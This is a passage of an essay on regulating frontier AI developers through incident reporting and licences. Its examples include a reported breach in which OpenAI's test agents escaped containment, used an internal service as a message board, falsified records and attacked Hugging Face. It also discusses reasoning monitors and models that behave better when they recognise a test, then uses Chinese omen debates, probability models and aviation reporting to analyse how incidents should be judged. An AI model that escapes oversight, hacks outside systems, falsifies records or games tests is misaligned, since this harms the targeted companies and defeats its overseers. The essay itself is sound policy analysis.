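Those reports describe a situation much like that of an official whose bad news never reaches the throne. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand this or what it meant. Nobody has shown that the staff hid anything. They may have thought the problem was minor, since the test was supposed to produce hacking, but a regulator would have heard nothing in either case.

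The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They provided the counts of agents and the evidence of falsified records.

OpenAI did not let Wijk and colleagues examine the events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how the company investigated and fixed the problem. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which Greenblatt (2026) describes as the period OpenAI defined. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents but contains very little about the company. An authority deciding whether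 to let OpenAI go on developing models would need to know at least as much about the company as about the agents.

Nothing in the public account of the breach came from incident reporting under SB 53. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

### What followed

OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the monitoring was not running on the tests involved. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the activity that triggered it.

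A licence might well impose conditions like these, but OpenAI chose them for itself and can drop them. KQED notes that the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, had recently found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

The attack also reopened an argument about SB 1047, a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress by then and had good reason to want his first bill vindicated. Still, an auditor might have looked at the company's safety practices, which the August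 investigators had agreed not to examine. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they publicly called for SB 53 to be stronger. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without an incident report. He opened a formal investigation into the attack in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that reports of a federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers appeared the day before Bonta announced the subpoena.

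Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. Its title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but does not mention SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still come into the case. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations.

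The most important claim in the complaint is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI has admitted to the state. On 28 July, before this admission, OpenAI had said that its review was turning up "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services, and nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The two statements are compatible, because the review was unfinished and many of the incidents may have been minor, but anyone who had read only the July statement would have been surprised by the later figure.

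### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

OpenAI deserves some credit for speaking up. It announced its role the day after discovering it, and then published details that no outsider could have found. Wijk and colleagues thought the access they received set an excellent precedent.

But OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the attack quiet. Hugging Face had already announced it and told the police. By the time the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It would probably have identified OpenAI before long, and OpenAI would look much better admitting the attack early than being exposed.

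The events of early July better show what happens when nobody outside has noticed. On 5 July OpenAI found that someone had taken over one of its internal services. On 6 July it privately told the software's maker about the flaw, and on 7 July it resumed testing. Its reports mention no public announcement until 21 July, after the agents had attacked another company. The leaders involved may not have understood what had happened, so the delay does not prove concealment.

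Other developers' silence is just as hard to interpret. In July KQED listed Meta among the companies that had disclosed no containment failures, but warned that this did not mean there had been none. Meta later disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic disclosed the same about its own agents, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those events either. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth.

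For now, a company that volunteers information can look more dangerous than one that says nothing. Arnold and Llerena expect more open companies to attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Nobody can calculate the number of undisclosed incidents from the disclosed ones, because companies choose which to disclose.

Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public log lists 28 incidents. If the log counts the same kind of event as the 80 or more cases OpenAI admitted to the state, OpenAI had made public about a third of the cases it knew of. This estimate is rough because the two counts may cover different kinds of event, and the figure of 28 comes from a small local news site. The 80 also exclude any escape that OpenAI never noticed.

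## How much a disaster or an incident says about the one in charge

Even if OpenAI had published all of the 80 or more cases in which it lost control of its agents, a regulator would still have had to decide whether 80 was a lot, because the number of incidents a company has depends on luck as well as care. If every official and developer reported honestly, chance would be the only remaining difficulty. Chinese critics of omens worked on this problem for well over a thousand years, and some of their arguments were good.

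### The sceptics

Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, based his case on his understanding of Heaven, or *tian* in Chinese, a word that can also mean the sky or nature. Seiwert, in *Xunzi*, explains that Xunzi used it for a natural world that follows constant laws. In the translation Seiwert reprints, nature's course "does not perish because of the actions of a Jie". Jie was the tyrant who lost the throne of the Xia dynasty.

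Xunzi supported this by comparing Jie with Yu, the admired founder of the same dynasty. The sun, moon and stars moved in the same way under both rulers, and crops grew and ripened in the same seasons, so neither the sky nor the seasons could explain why Yu brought order and Jie brought chaos. He likewise argued that rain after a prayer proves nothing, because rain also falls when nobody has prayed. Every age has had eclipses, storms out of season and new stars, and Xunzi thought people could marvel at them but had no reason to fear them.

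Wang Chong, writing in the first century CE, attacked the belief that disasters are Heaven's reprimands. *The Principle of Dong Zhongshu's Omen Discourse and Wang Chong's Criticism* (Yang, 2016) translates much of his chapter on the subject. Wang Chong observed that people fall ill, cooks spoil dishes and odd things happen in ordinary households, yet nobody thinks Heaven is reprimanding the patient or the cook. He saw no reason to treat a flood differently because it struck a whole state.

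Wang Chong also thought Heaven's method made no sense. According to the theory of his day, punishing people at the wrong time produced cold weather. A Heaven that wanted to correct the ruler should then have sent warmth, but the theory held that it sent more cold, which Wang Chong compared to adding salt to a dish that is already too sour. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a warning doesn't have to fix the problem. Pain can help an injured person locate the injury even though it makes him feel worse.

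Wang Chong made a better argument against Gu Yong, the governor who blamed Emperor Cheng's companions for Halley's Comet. Gu Yong had predicted that disasters would return unless the emperor reformed, and had offered to wait in shackles until they did. The disasters did return, but Wang Chong replied that anyone who steps on frost knows that ice is coming. They would have returned whether or not Heaven was angry, so Gu Yong's correct prediction was not evidence that Heaven was angry.

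Wang Chong never held high office, but Wang Anshi, who took up the argument a thousand years later, was chief minister to Emperor Shenzong of the Song dynasty and had a large programme of economic reforms to defend. Sun (孙小淳, 2004), in *北宋政治变革中的“天文灾异”论说*, describes how Wang Anshi's opponents blamed the reforms for earthquakes, and how one official cited reports of earth falling from the sky and hair growing out of the ground as evidence against them.

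In 1070 Sima Guang, whose chronicle includes the story of the rain of 754, drafted an examination question inviting candidates to refute the view that eclipses and earthquakes follow regular patterns and need not be feared. The emperor rejected the question, but it bothered him, and he asked Wang Anshi about it the next day. During a long drought in 1074, the emperor considered cancelling several of the reforms. Wang Anshi told him that even the sage kings had suffered floods and droughts, and that harvests had been good for years. The emperor answered that this was no small matter, and that he was afraid because something in his government still needed correcting.

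A comet appeared the following year. The emperor withdrew from the main hall, ate more plainly and invited criticism, which Wang Anshi's opponents supplied. Wang Anshi replied that comets had appeared twice early in the reign of a Jin dynasty emperor who, by Wang's count, stayed on the throne for 28 years, contrary to the standard manual of astrology. One counterexample refutes only a strict rule, and comets might still have been bad news on average. But he also argued more generally that the sky and human affairs are always changing, so people who are free to match events in one with events in the other, however far apart in time, will always find some coincidences.

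After AD 159, officials under Emperor Huan reported about 7.5 omens a year. If each omen had only a one in ten chance of preceding an event that seemed to fit it, seven or eight would seem to come true by luck over ten years at that rate.

Wang Anshi had an obvious interest in this conclusion, as his opponents had in theirs. But in a commentary on the "Great Plan" from about 1063, before he came to power, he had already rejected the practice of tracing each disaster to a particular fault. He thought this practice made rulers timid, but also that rulers became lazy if they believed disasters had nothing to do with them. He advised them to respond to a disaster by checking their government against sound principles. He still partly followed the old customs himself, and ten days after the comet appeared he asked the emperor to punish him for it. The emperor refused, and the comet disappeared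 two days later.

Fu Bi, an earlier chief minister, defended the fear of omens for a different reason. According to the official history of the Song, he said that an emperor has nothing to fear except Heaven, and without that fear might do anything. He may have been right that the fear restrained emperors, but it could have done so even if omens were not signs from Heaven.

Eclipses were especially awkward for believers in omens because astronomers learned to predict them. If the motions of the sun and moon fix an eclipse years in advance, the ruler's recent conduct cannot have caused it. *Don't listen to the sceptics* (Morgan, 2019) quotes a scholar who remarks that eclipses should then have lost their astrological importance, but that they kept it until modern times. At court, the same eclipse could both test the astronomers' calculations and oblige the emperor to examine his conscience.

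### Drought is chance, famine is government

The best defence of judging rulers by disasters comes from Xunzi himself. He thought people should fear what he called human monstrosities: careless ploughing, unfair regulations, and grain so expensive that people starve and lie dead along the roads. He wrote that flood and drought could not cause a famine if a ruler looked after farming and limited his spending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* explains that, in his view, disasters strike every state but a well-governed one is prepared.

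Xunzi overstated this, since a long enough drought will empty any granary. It is enough for the defence that, although drought is a matter of chance, a famine after it depends partly on the granaries and the relief, as Mencius had told King Hui.

Lu Jia, a statesman of the early Han, argued that drought was also a sign of misrule, using an early version of Dong Zhongshu's argument about *qi*. No one showed that bad government affects the weather, so this did not answer Xunzi. Later scholars mostly rejected Xunzi anyway, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this mainly to his low opinion of human nature and the bad reputation of his pupils.

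Likelihood ratios put numbers on the difference between the drought and the famine. Each is the probability of an observation if the ruler is bad, divided by its probability if he is good. Suppose that droughts come one year in five under any ruler, and that famine follows half of all droughts under a bad ruler but only a tenth under a good one. A drought then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about the ruler, while a famine after a drought has a ratio of 5. A drought without famine favours the good ruler by 1.8 to 1, because 90% of droughts pass without famine under a good ruler and 50% under a bad one. In a year without drought, people learn little about the granaries.

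AI incidents usually contain some of each. Criminals may try to steal any valuable model, so an attempted theft is weak evidence about the company that owns it. How far the thieves get and how soon the company notices them are much stronger evidence. In the July attack, it is hard to know whether another company's agents would have tried to cheat on the same test. It is easier to blame OpenAI for taking nine days to discover what its own agents had done.

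### Two imaginary developers

Suppose a safe developer averages two incidents a year and an unsafe one averages six. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ incidents a year, the probability of exactly *k* is λ<sup>k</sup>e<sup>−λ</sup>/*k*!, where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*.

A developer reports five incidents in a year. The safe developer would have exactly five in 3.6% of years and the unsafe one in 16.1%, so this count is about 4.5 times as likely if the developer is unsafe.

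The probability that the developer is unsafe also depends on how common unsafe developers are. If half of all developers are unsafe, five incidents make the probability 4.5 in 5.5, or 82%. If only one in ten is unsafe, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of "safe", and five incidents raise the probability of "unsafe" to just 33%.

Each further incident multiplies the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" by three, because the unsafe developer has three times the rate. A year with no incidents favours "safe" by 55 to 1, and a year with seven favours "unsafe" by 40 to 1. Three incidents favour "safe" by only 2 to 1 and four favour "unsafe" by only 1.5 to 1, and both developers will often have three or four.

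If the regulator revoked the licence of any developer that had five or more incidents in a year, the safe developer would break the rule in 5.3% of years and would have a 42% chance of breaking it at least once in ten years. The unsafe developer would stay under the limit in 28.5% of years. Raising the limit would spare the safe developer more often but also the unsafe one, and lowering it would do the reverse.

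| Incidents in a year that cost the licence | Safe developer loses it in a given year | Safe developer loses it within ten years | Unsafe developer keeps it in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14.3% | 79% | 15.1% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 42% | 28.5% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 15% | 44.6% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 4% | 60.6% |

Counting incidents over a longer period would make the regulator less likely to revoke a safe developer's licence. If it counted over two years and revoked the licence at eight or more incidents, it would catch the unsafe developer 91% of the time, compared with 92% over two years under the yearly limit of five. The safe developer's chance of losing its licence within ten years would fall from 42% to 23%. The disadvantage is that an unsafe developer would keep its licence for the full two years, however bad the first year was, unless the regulator could also act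 sooner in an extreme case.

Real incidents would be harder to judge than these. A company whose agents do ten times as much work as a rival's might have ten times as many incidents while taking the same care. A fair rule would have to count incidents per million hours of agents' work, or something similar, so the regulator would need to know how much work the agents did. Bielenstein made a simpler correction of this kind by calculating yearly rates of omens.

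Incidents also come in clusters, because copies of a model share its faults. Suppose the safe developer still averages two incidents a year, but each fault causes two at once. It would reach five or more in 8.0% of years instead of 5.3%. Clusters can also be far bigger, as when about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could count that attack as one incident or 700. Counting it as one seems right for judging how often OpenAI's precautions fail, but the attack then counts as no worse than a single agent misusing a password.

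### Catastrophes and near misses

A regulator cares most about catastrophes, but they are so rare that a clean record shows little about a developer's true rate. Suppose a developer has gone *n* years without a catastrophe. If its true rate were 3/*n* a year, it would have had only about a 5% chance of avoiding one for that long, so rates above 3/*n* are unlikely. After ten clean years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 a year, or about one catastrophe every three years. To show by this method that the rate was below one in a hundred years, a developer would need 300 clean years.

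The likelihood ratio is just as discouraging. If a safe developer causes a catastrophe once in a thousand years on average and an unsafe one once in a hundred, ten clean years favour "safe" by only 1.09 to 1. A catastrophe in any one year would favour "unsafe" by about 10 to 1. That is good evidence, but the regulator would get it only after failing at its main job of preventing catastrophes.

Near misses, such as the events at OpenAI that preceded the July attack, are much more common. If a safe developer had 20 near misses a year and an unsafe one had 60, a regulator could use a single year's count to tell them apart more than 99% of the time.

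A regulator that counted near misses would know their rate well, but not how that rate relates to catastrophes. A near miss is evidence that one precaution failed and that either another worked or the developer was lucky. A developer that sets many alarms and stops every escape within minutes might have more near misses than a developer with one strong barrier, and still be safer.

This uncertainty limits how much can be learned from counting near misses. Suppose that 80% of dangerous developers and 40% of safe ones have a high rate of near misses. Then even knowing for certain that a developer's rate is high would favour "dangerous" over "safe" by only 2 to 1, and counting for another ten years would not improve on that. Investigating individual near misses would help, because investigators could find out what stopped each one from becoming worse and whether it would work again.

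### The Astra pause

Tests of what a model can do are available even earlier, before anything goes wrong outside the laboratory. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on a model because of a test result.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says that, based on recent tests, the company could not rule out a "critical" ability to hack in Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower, at "high".

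OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended automated monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

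OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to an incident, the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. Its pause of 7 August was instead a response to what a model might be able to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes both pauses and puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

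"Cannot rule out" is a low standard of proof, but it was the right one here because, if the early tests had been misleading, OpenAI would have lost some time and money and could have resumed work once it found out. Evidence that weak should not be enough to revoke a company's licence.

Later tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than its predecessor on these, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could hardly have memorised. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands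 on the underlying computer.

These results are strong evidence about Astra's abilities, but how much harm it does also depends on who gets to use it, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it attacks systems without being asked. OpenAI tested the last of these with decoys. It gave models the hardest tasks from the test that led to the July attack and watched whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, tried in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions. OpenAI reports that Astra, its most capable model at hacking, never tried.

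OpenAI notes that these figures describe test conditions, not normal use. Even if Astra had behaved perfectly in 100 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as for catastrophes. At that rate, hundreds of agents would misbehave in a test as large as the one that went wrong in July. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test.

Astra's skill at hacking is very weak evidence of how careful OpenAI is, since careful and careless companies can both train a capable model. In Xunzi's terms, it is closer to the drought than to the famine. OpenAI's response is better evidence and counts in its favour, although OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when to resume its largest training run, which it did on 28 August.

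Other companies are harder to judge by this standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. In February it had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control of it, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions. Anthropic's decision to continue is about equally likely whether it had better safeguards than OpenAI or a lower standard for them.

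### Sharks, storms and voters

Modern voters also judge rulers by disasters, and political scientists have tried to measure how well they do it. In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. No president could have prevented the attacks, so the two conclude that suffering voters punish governments blindly. They also estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too wet or too dry.

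The shark result has not held up well. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall compiled data on every fatal shark attack in American history and the county results of every presidential election from 1872 to 2012. They found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. Wilson's apparent loss in New Jersey shrank when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. The same analysis also often found an "effect" in elections in states with no shark attacks, because coastal counties vote differently from inland ones for many reasons. Achen and Bartels defended their finding in a reply, but Fowler and Hall have the stronger argument, at least about sharks. Their objection is close to Wang Anshi's, since across enough elections and beaches, some attacks will coincide with lost votes by chance.

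Other research suggests that voters distinguish between a disaster and the government's response to it. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in *Make It Rain?* (2011) that American voters punish presidents and governors for damage from severe weather, but respond much more strongly to what those politicians do about it. When a governor asks for federal disaster aid and the president refuses, the president loses votes and the governor gains them.

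In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who want votes therefore have a reason to spend on relief after a disaster rather than on preparing for one.

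A regulator could easily make the same mistake with AI developers. OpenAI's quick announcement in July and its expensive repairs afterwards were highly visible. A company that had isolated its test environment properly would have had nothing to announce, and its record would look the same as that of a merely lucky company. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to inspect the test environments before anything escaped, as the Qianlong emperor's officials tried to do with the granaries in Gansu.

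## What happens to reports when permission depends on them

The two imaginary developers reported every incident they had, so the regulator only had to allow for luck. A real regulator sees only the incidents that reach it:

reported incidents = true incident rate × detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the share of incidents that the developer notices, and the reporting rate is the share of noticed incidents that it reports. Suppose three developers each report six incidents in a year. The first had six incidents and noticed them all. The second had 60 but monitored its models so badly that it noticed only six. The third had 60, noticed them all and withheld 54. The regulator can't tell from a low count whether a developer had few incidents, missed most of them or withheld most of them.

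A change in the count is just as hard to interpret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That 55% rise could mean that AI caused more harm, that more people used it, or that the people who collect cases found a larger share of them.

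Aviation has collected safety reports for half a century, and a fall in their number is still hard to interpret. In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which gathers reports from the staff of business-aviation companies, saw its numbers fall. According to the aviation news service AIN (2025), the Foundation said that flying might have become safer or that employees might have been participating less. The second explanation looked more likely because a separate reporting system run by NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes how NASA welcomed a record year in 2023, when its system received more than 100,000 reports. People who work with these reports therefore tend to welcome a rise and worry about a fall. Under a licence that ends when reports pass a limit, a rise would count against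 the developer.

Such a licence would also penalise better monitoring. If a developer went from noticing 30% of its incidents to noticing 90%, and reported every one it noticed, its number of reported incidents would triple even though its models had become no more dangerous.

### The safe developer loses its licence

In the earlier example, the safe developer averaged two incidents a year and the unsafe one six, and the regulator revoked the licence of any developer with five or more. Now suppose that both notice every incident, but the safe developer reports 90% of them and the unsafe one 20%. If each developer reports incidents at random, the number it reports still follows a Poisson distribution, with a lower average.

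| | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidents a year | 2 | 6 |
| Share reported | 90% | 20% |
| Average reports a year | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Loses licence in a given year if it reports everything | 5.3% | 71.5% |
| Loses licence in a given year at these reporting rates | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Over ten years, the safe developer has a 31% chance of losing its licence, while the unsafe one has a 7% chance. With many developers of each kind, the rule would gradually remove the safe ones from the industry.

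When both developers reported everything, five reports in a year favoured "unsafe" by 4.5 to 1. Now five reports favour "safe" by 4.2 to 1, and a year with no reports favours "unsafe" by 1.8 to 1. A regulator could correct for this if it knew the two reporting rates, but it would have to know how many incidents each developer was hiding, which is what it is trying to find out.

The unsafe developer sends fewer reports than the safe one once its reporting rate drops below 30%. Much lower rates may be common even among conscientious professionals. Paul Wilson, an official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told FlightGlobal that for every incident an air traffic controller reports, more than ten probably go unreported. That would put the reporting rate below 10%, although this is his impression and not a measurement.

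### When honesty pays

Whether a developer reports an incident depends partly on what it expects to happen if it does. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out the basic condition for self-reporting. Someone who has caused harm can admit it and pay a sanction *r*, or keep quiet and face a probability *p* of being caught and paying a larger sanction *s*. If he cares only about his expected payment, he will report when *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. A factory that faces a $1 million fine for hiding a chemical spill, and a 10% chance of being caught, will report the spill if the fine for reporting is $100,000 or less.

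Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting the sanction for reporting a spill so that a factory expects to pay the same amount whether it reports or not. The factory then has as much reason as before to prevent spills, and the authority saves money because it does not have to investigate the factories that confess.

Under a conditional licence, the main cost of reporting is the chance that the report ends the licence. Call that chance *q* and the value of the licence *L*. The developer reports if

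*q* × *L* ≤ *p* × *s*

Suppose the licence is worth $100 billion, a report has a 5% chance of ending it, and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering a concealed incident. Reporting then costs the developer an expected $5 billion. Concealment has the same expected cost only if the penalty for it is $50 billion.

Existing penalties are far smaller than this. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for failing to report. At a 10% chance of discovery, concealment has an expected cost of $100,000, so the developer in the example would report only if the chance of losing its licence were one in a million or less. At the $1 million a day in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a fine would take about 137 years to reach $50 billion. California set its fine for a law under which a company can't lose its licence because of a report. But if a legislature later added revocation to that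 law and left the fine unchanged, developers would have a strong reason to stop reporting.

The legislature could instead make concealment itself a ground for revocation. The penalty *s* is then the value of the licence, *L*, so the condition becomes *q* × *L* ≤ *p* × *L*, and *L* cancels. The developer reports as long as discovery is at least as likely as revocation after an honest report. In the example, the chance of discovery is 10% and the chance of revocation after a report is 5%, so the developer reports, whether its licence is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion.

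This is a large improvement, because nobody has to put a value on the licence or collect a fine of $50 billion. But it works best for minor incidents, which are so unlikely to end the licence that even a small chance of discovery is enough to make the developer report them. If an incident is so alarming that an honest report would end the licence half the time, the developer will hide it unless the chance of discovery is at least 50%. The chance is probably that high if the incident injured members of the public, but it may be close to zero if the only evidence is on the developer's own computers, as it was when OpenAI's agents took over an internal service in early July. The regulator would then receive reports of trivial events and of disasters it would have heard about anyway, but miss the serious warnings in between.

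The threat also has to be believable. If developers expect the regulator to revoke a licence for concealment only half the time, a 10% chance of discovery deters them no more than a 5% chance would if revocation were certain.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is that a developer can choose not to look for incidents. Kaplow and Shavell mention that some people fail to report because they don't know what they have done, such as a firm unaware that one of its chemicals is a regulated poison, but a developer might prefer to stay ignorant. In the example, each incident it notices costs it an expected $5 billion, even if it responds in the cheapest way. A developer that expects two incidents a year could therefore avoid nearly $10 billion in expected costs by switching off its alarms. If an incident came to light anyway, the developer could truthfully say it had not known.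 Heavier penalties for concealment strengthen the incentive to stay ignorant, because they apply only to what the developer has noticed. A law that punishes concealment therefore also has to require monitoring.

The model also treats the company as one person, though dozens of employees may know about an incident. If each has an independent 1% chance of telling someone outside, the chance of a leak is about 10% when ten people know and 63% when a hundred do. Protecting employees who speak out makes leaks more likely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, includes such protection among its principles. But executives who understand this may tell fewer people about an incident, including some who could have helped to fix the fault.

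Hiding incidents makes it riskier to report later ones. If a developer has hidden nine incidents, reporting the tenth may start an investigation that uncovers the others. A company that stays silent once because it is in a hurry may then have to stay silent about later incidents to keep the first one hidden.

Kaplow and Shavell see a second advantage in self-reporting. The person who reports pays a definite sum instead of waiting to see whether he is caught, and most people will give up something for that certainty. A licence could easily remove this advantage, because a developer whose report has a 5% chance of ending its licence still faces an uncertain penalty. The regulator could restore some of the certainty by announcing in advance how it will respond to each kind of report.

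Finally, some people report because they think they should, or because they want help. This is one reason the safe developer in the example might report 90% of its incidents, regardless of the formula's result. A rule that revokes licences for high counts penalises these people for reporting, and they may gradually report less as they see what happens to colleagues who were frank.

### China's limits on accidental deaths

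In 2004, China's government began a programme that set something close to a limit on incidents. It gave each province "death ceilings", or maximum numbers of accidental deaths in different categories. Officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling would find it harder to win promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the number of deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings.

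The comparison can reveal false reporting because nobody controls the exact number of fatal accidents in a province. Suppose a province averages 100 deaths a year from one kind of accident, and its ceiling is also 100. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the province has a 19.5% chance of recording between 96 and 100 and an 18.6% chance of recording between 101 and 105. Honest figures from many provinces should therefore fall just above the ceiling nearly as often as at or just below it.

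Fisman and Wang found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category of accident, which they fairly call suggestive of manipulation. An official close to the limit in December could have kept the figure down honestly by closing the mines until January. But it is hard to see how real precautions could have controlled every type of accident so precisely.

Some provinces also gave safety incentives to their municipal officials, and recorded accidental deaths fell more in those provinces. Fisman and Wang take this as a sign that incentives at different levels of government reinforce one another. The ceilings may well have saved lives, but the incentives gave municipal officials as much reason to leave deaths unreported as to prevent them, so some of the fall may have come from underreporting.

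A regulator that revoked licences at five incidents should expect many developers to report four. A developer could do this without lying, by treating two related escapes as a single incident, much as a Qing surveyor could move a village's losses over the threshold for tax relief. The regulator would also struggle to prove that developers were doing this. Fisman and Wang had data on several categories of death in every province, but there are only about five frontier laboratories, and one that reported four incidents in a year might really have had four.

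### What aviation offers in exchange for a report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

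The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following spring, but pilots' groups did not trust it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces this partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied information for that study believed that the FAA had not shared the results with them and had manipulated or left out data. Eisenbraun also describes a scheme, begun in 1968, that at first offered a form of immunity to people who reported near collisions. The FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so far that they were no longer useful, and the scheme ended in 1971.

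The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. Its designers had expected around 2,000 a year and got more than 5,000. According to NASA's newsletter, the system now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Some recent reports come from airlines, which can forward copies of reports their staff already made internally.

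FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. The form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps the strip and sends it back as a receipt, keeps no copy, and removes anything else in the report that could identify someone. The FAA may not use the report to punish anybody. If it learns of a violation in another way, such as from a controller who saw it on radar, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. But it will not fine him or suspend his certificate if he meets four conditions:

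- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that he was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found him in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- He can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

The FAA has removed nearly all the harm that reporting could do to a pilot, while keeping the penalty for those who stay silent. A pilot who fears that someone noticed his mistake can protect his certificate by filling in a form, so even a small chance of discovery is a reason to report. The last condition also partly addresses the problem of not looking, because the ten days can start when the pilot should have known about the mistake.

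Reporters in Denmark lost such protection in 1997, when a freedom of information law forced the country's aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment, and made it illegal for the authorities to disclose a report. A paper published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes a clear improvement after two years.

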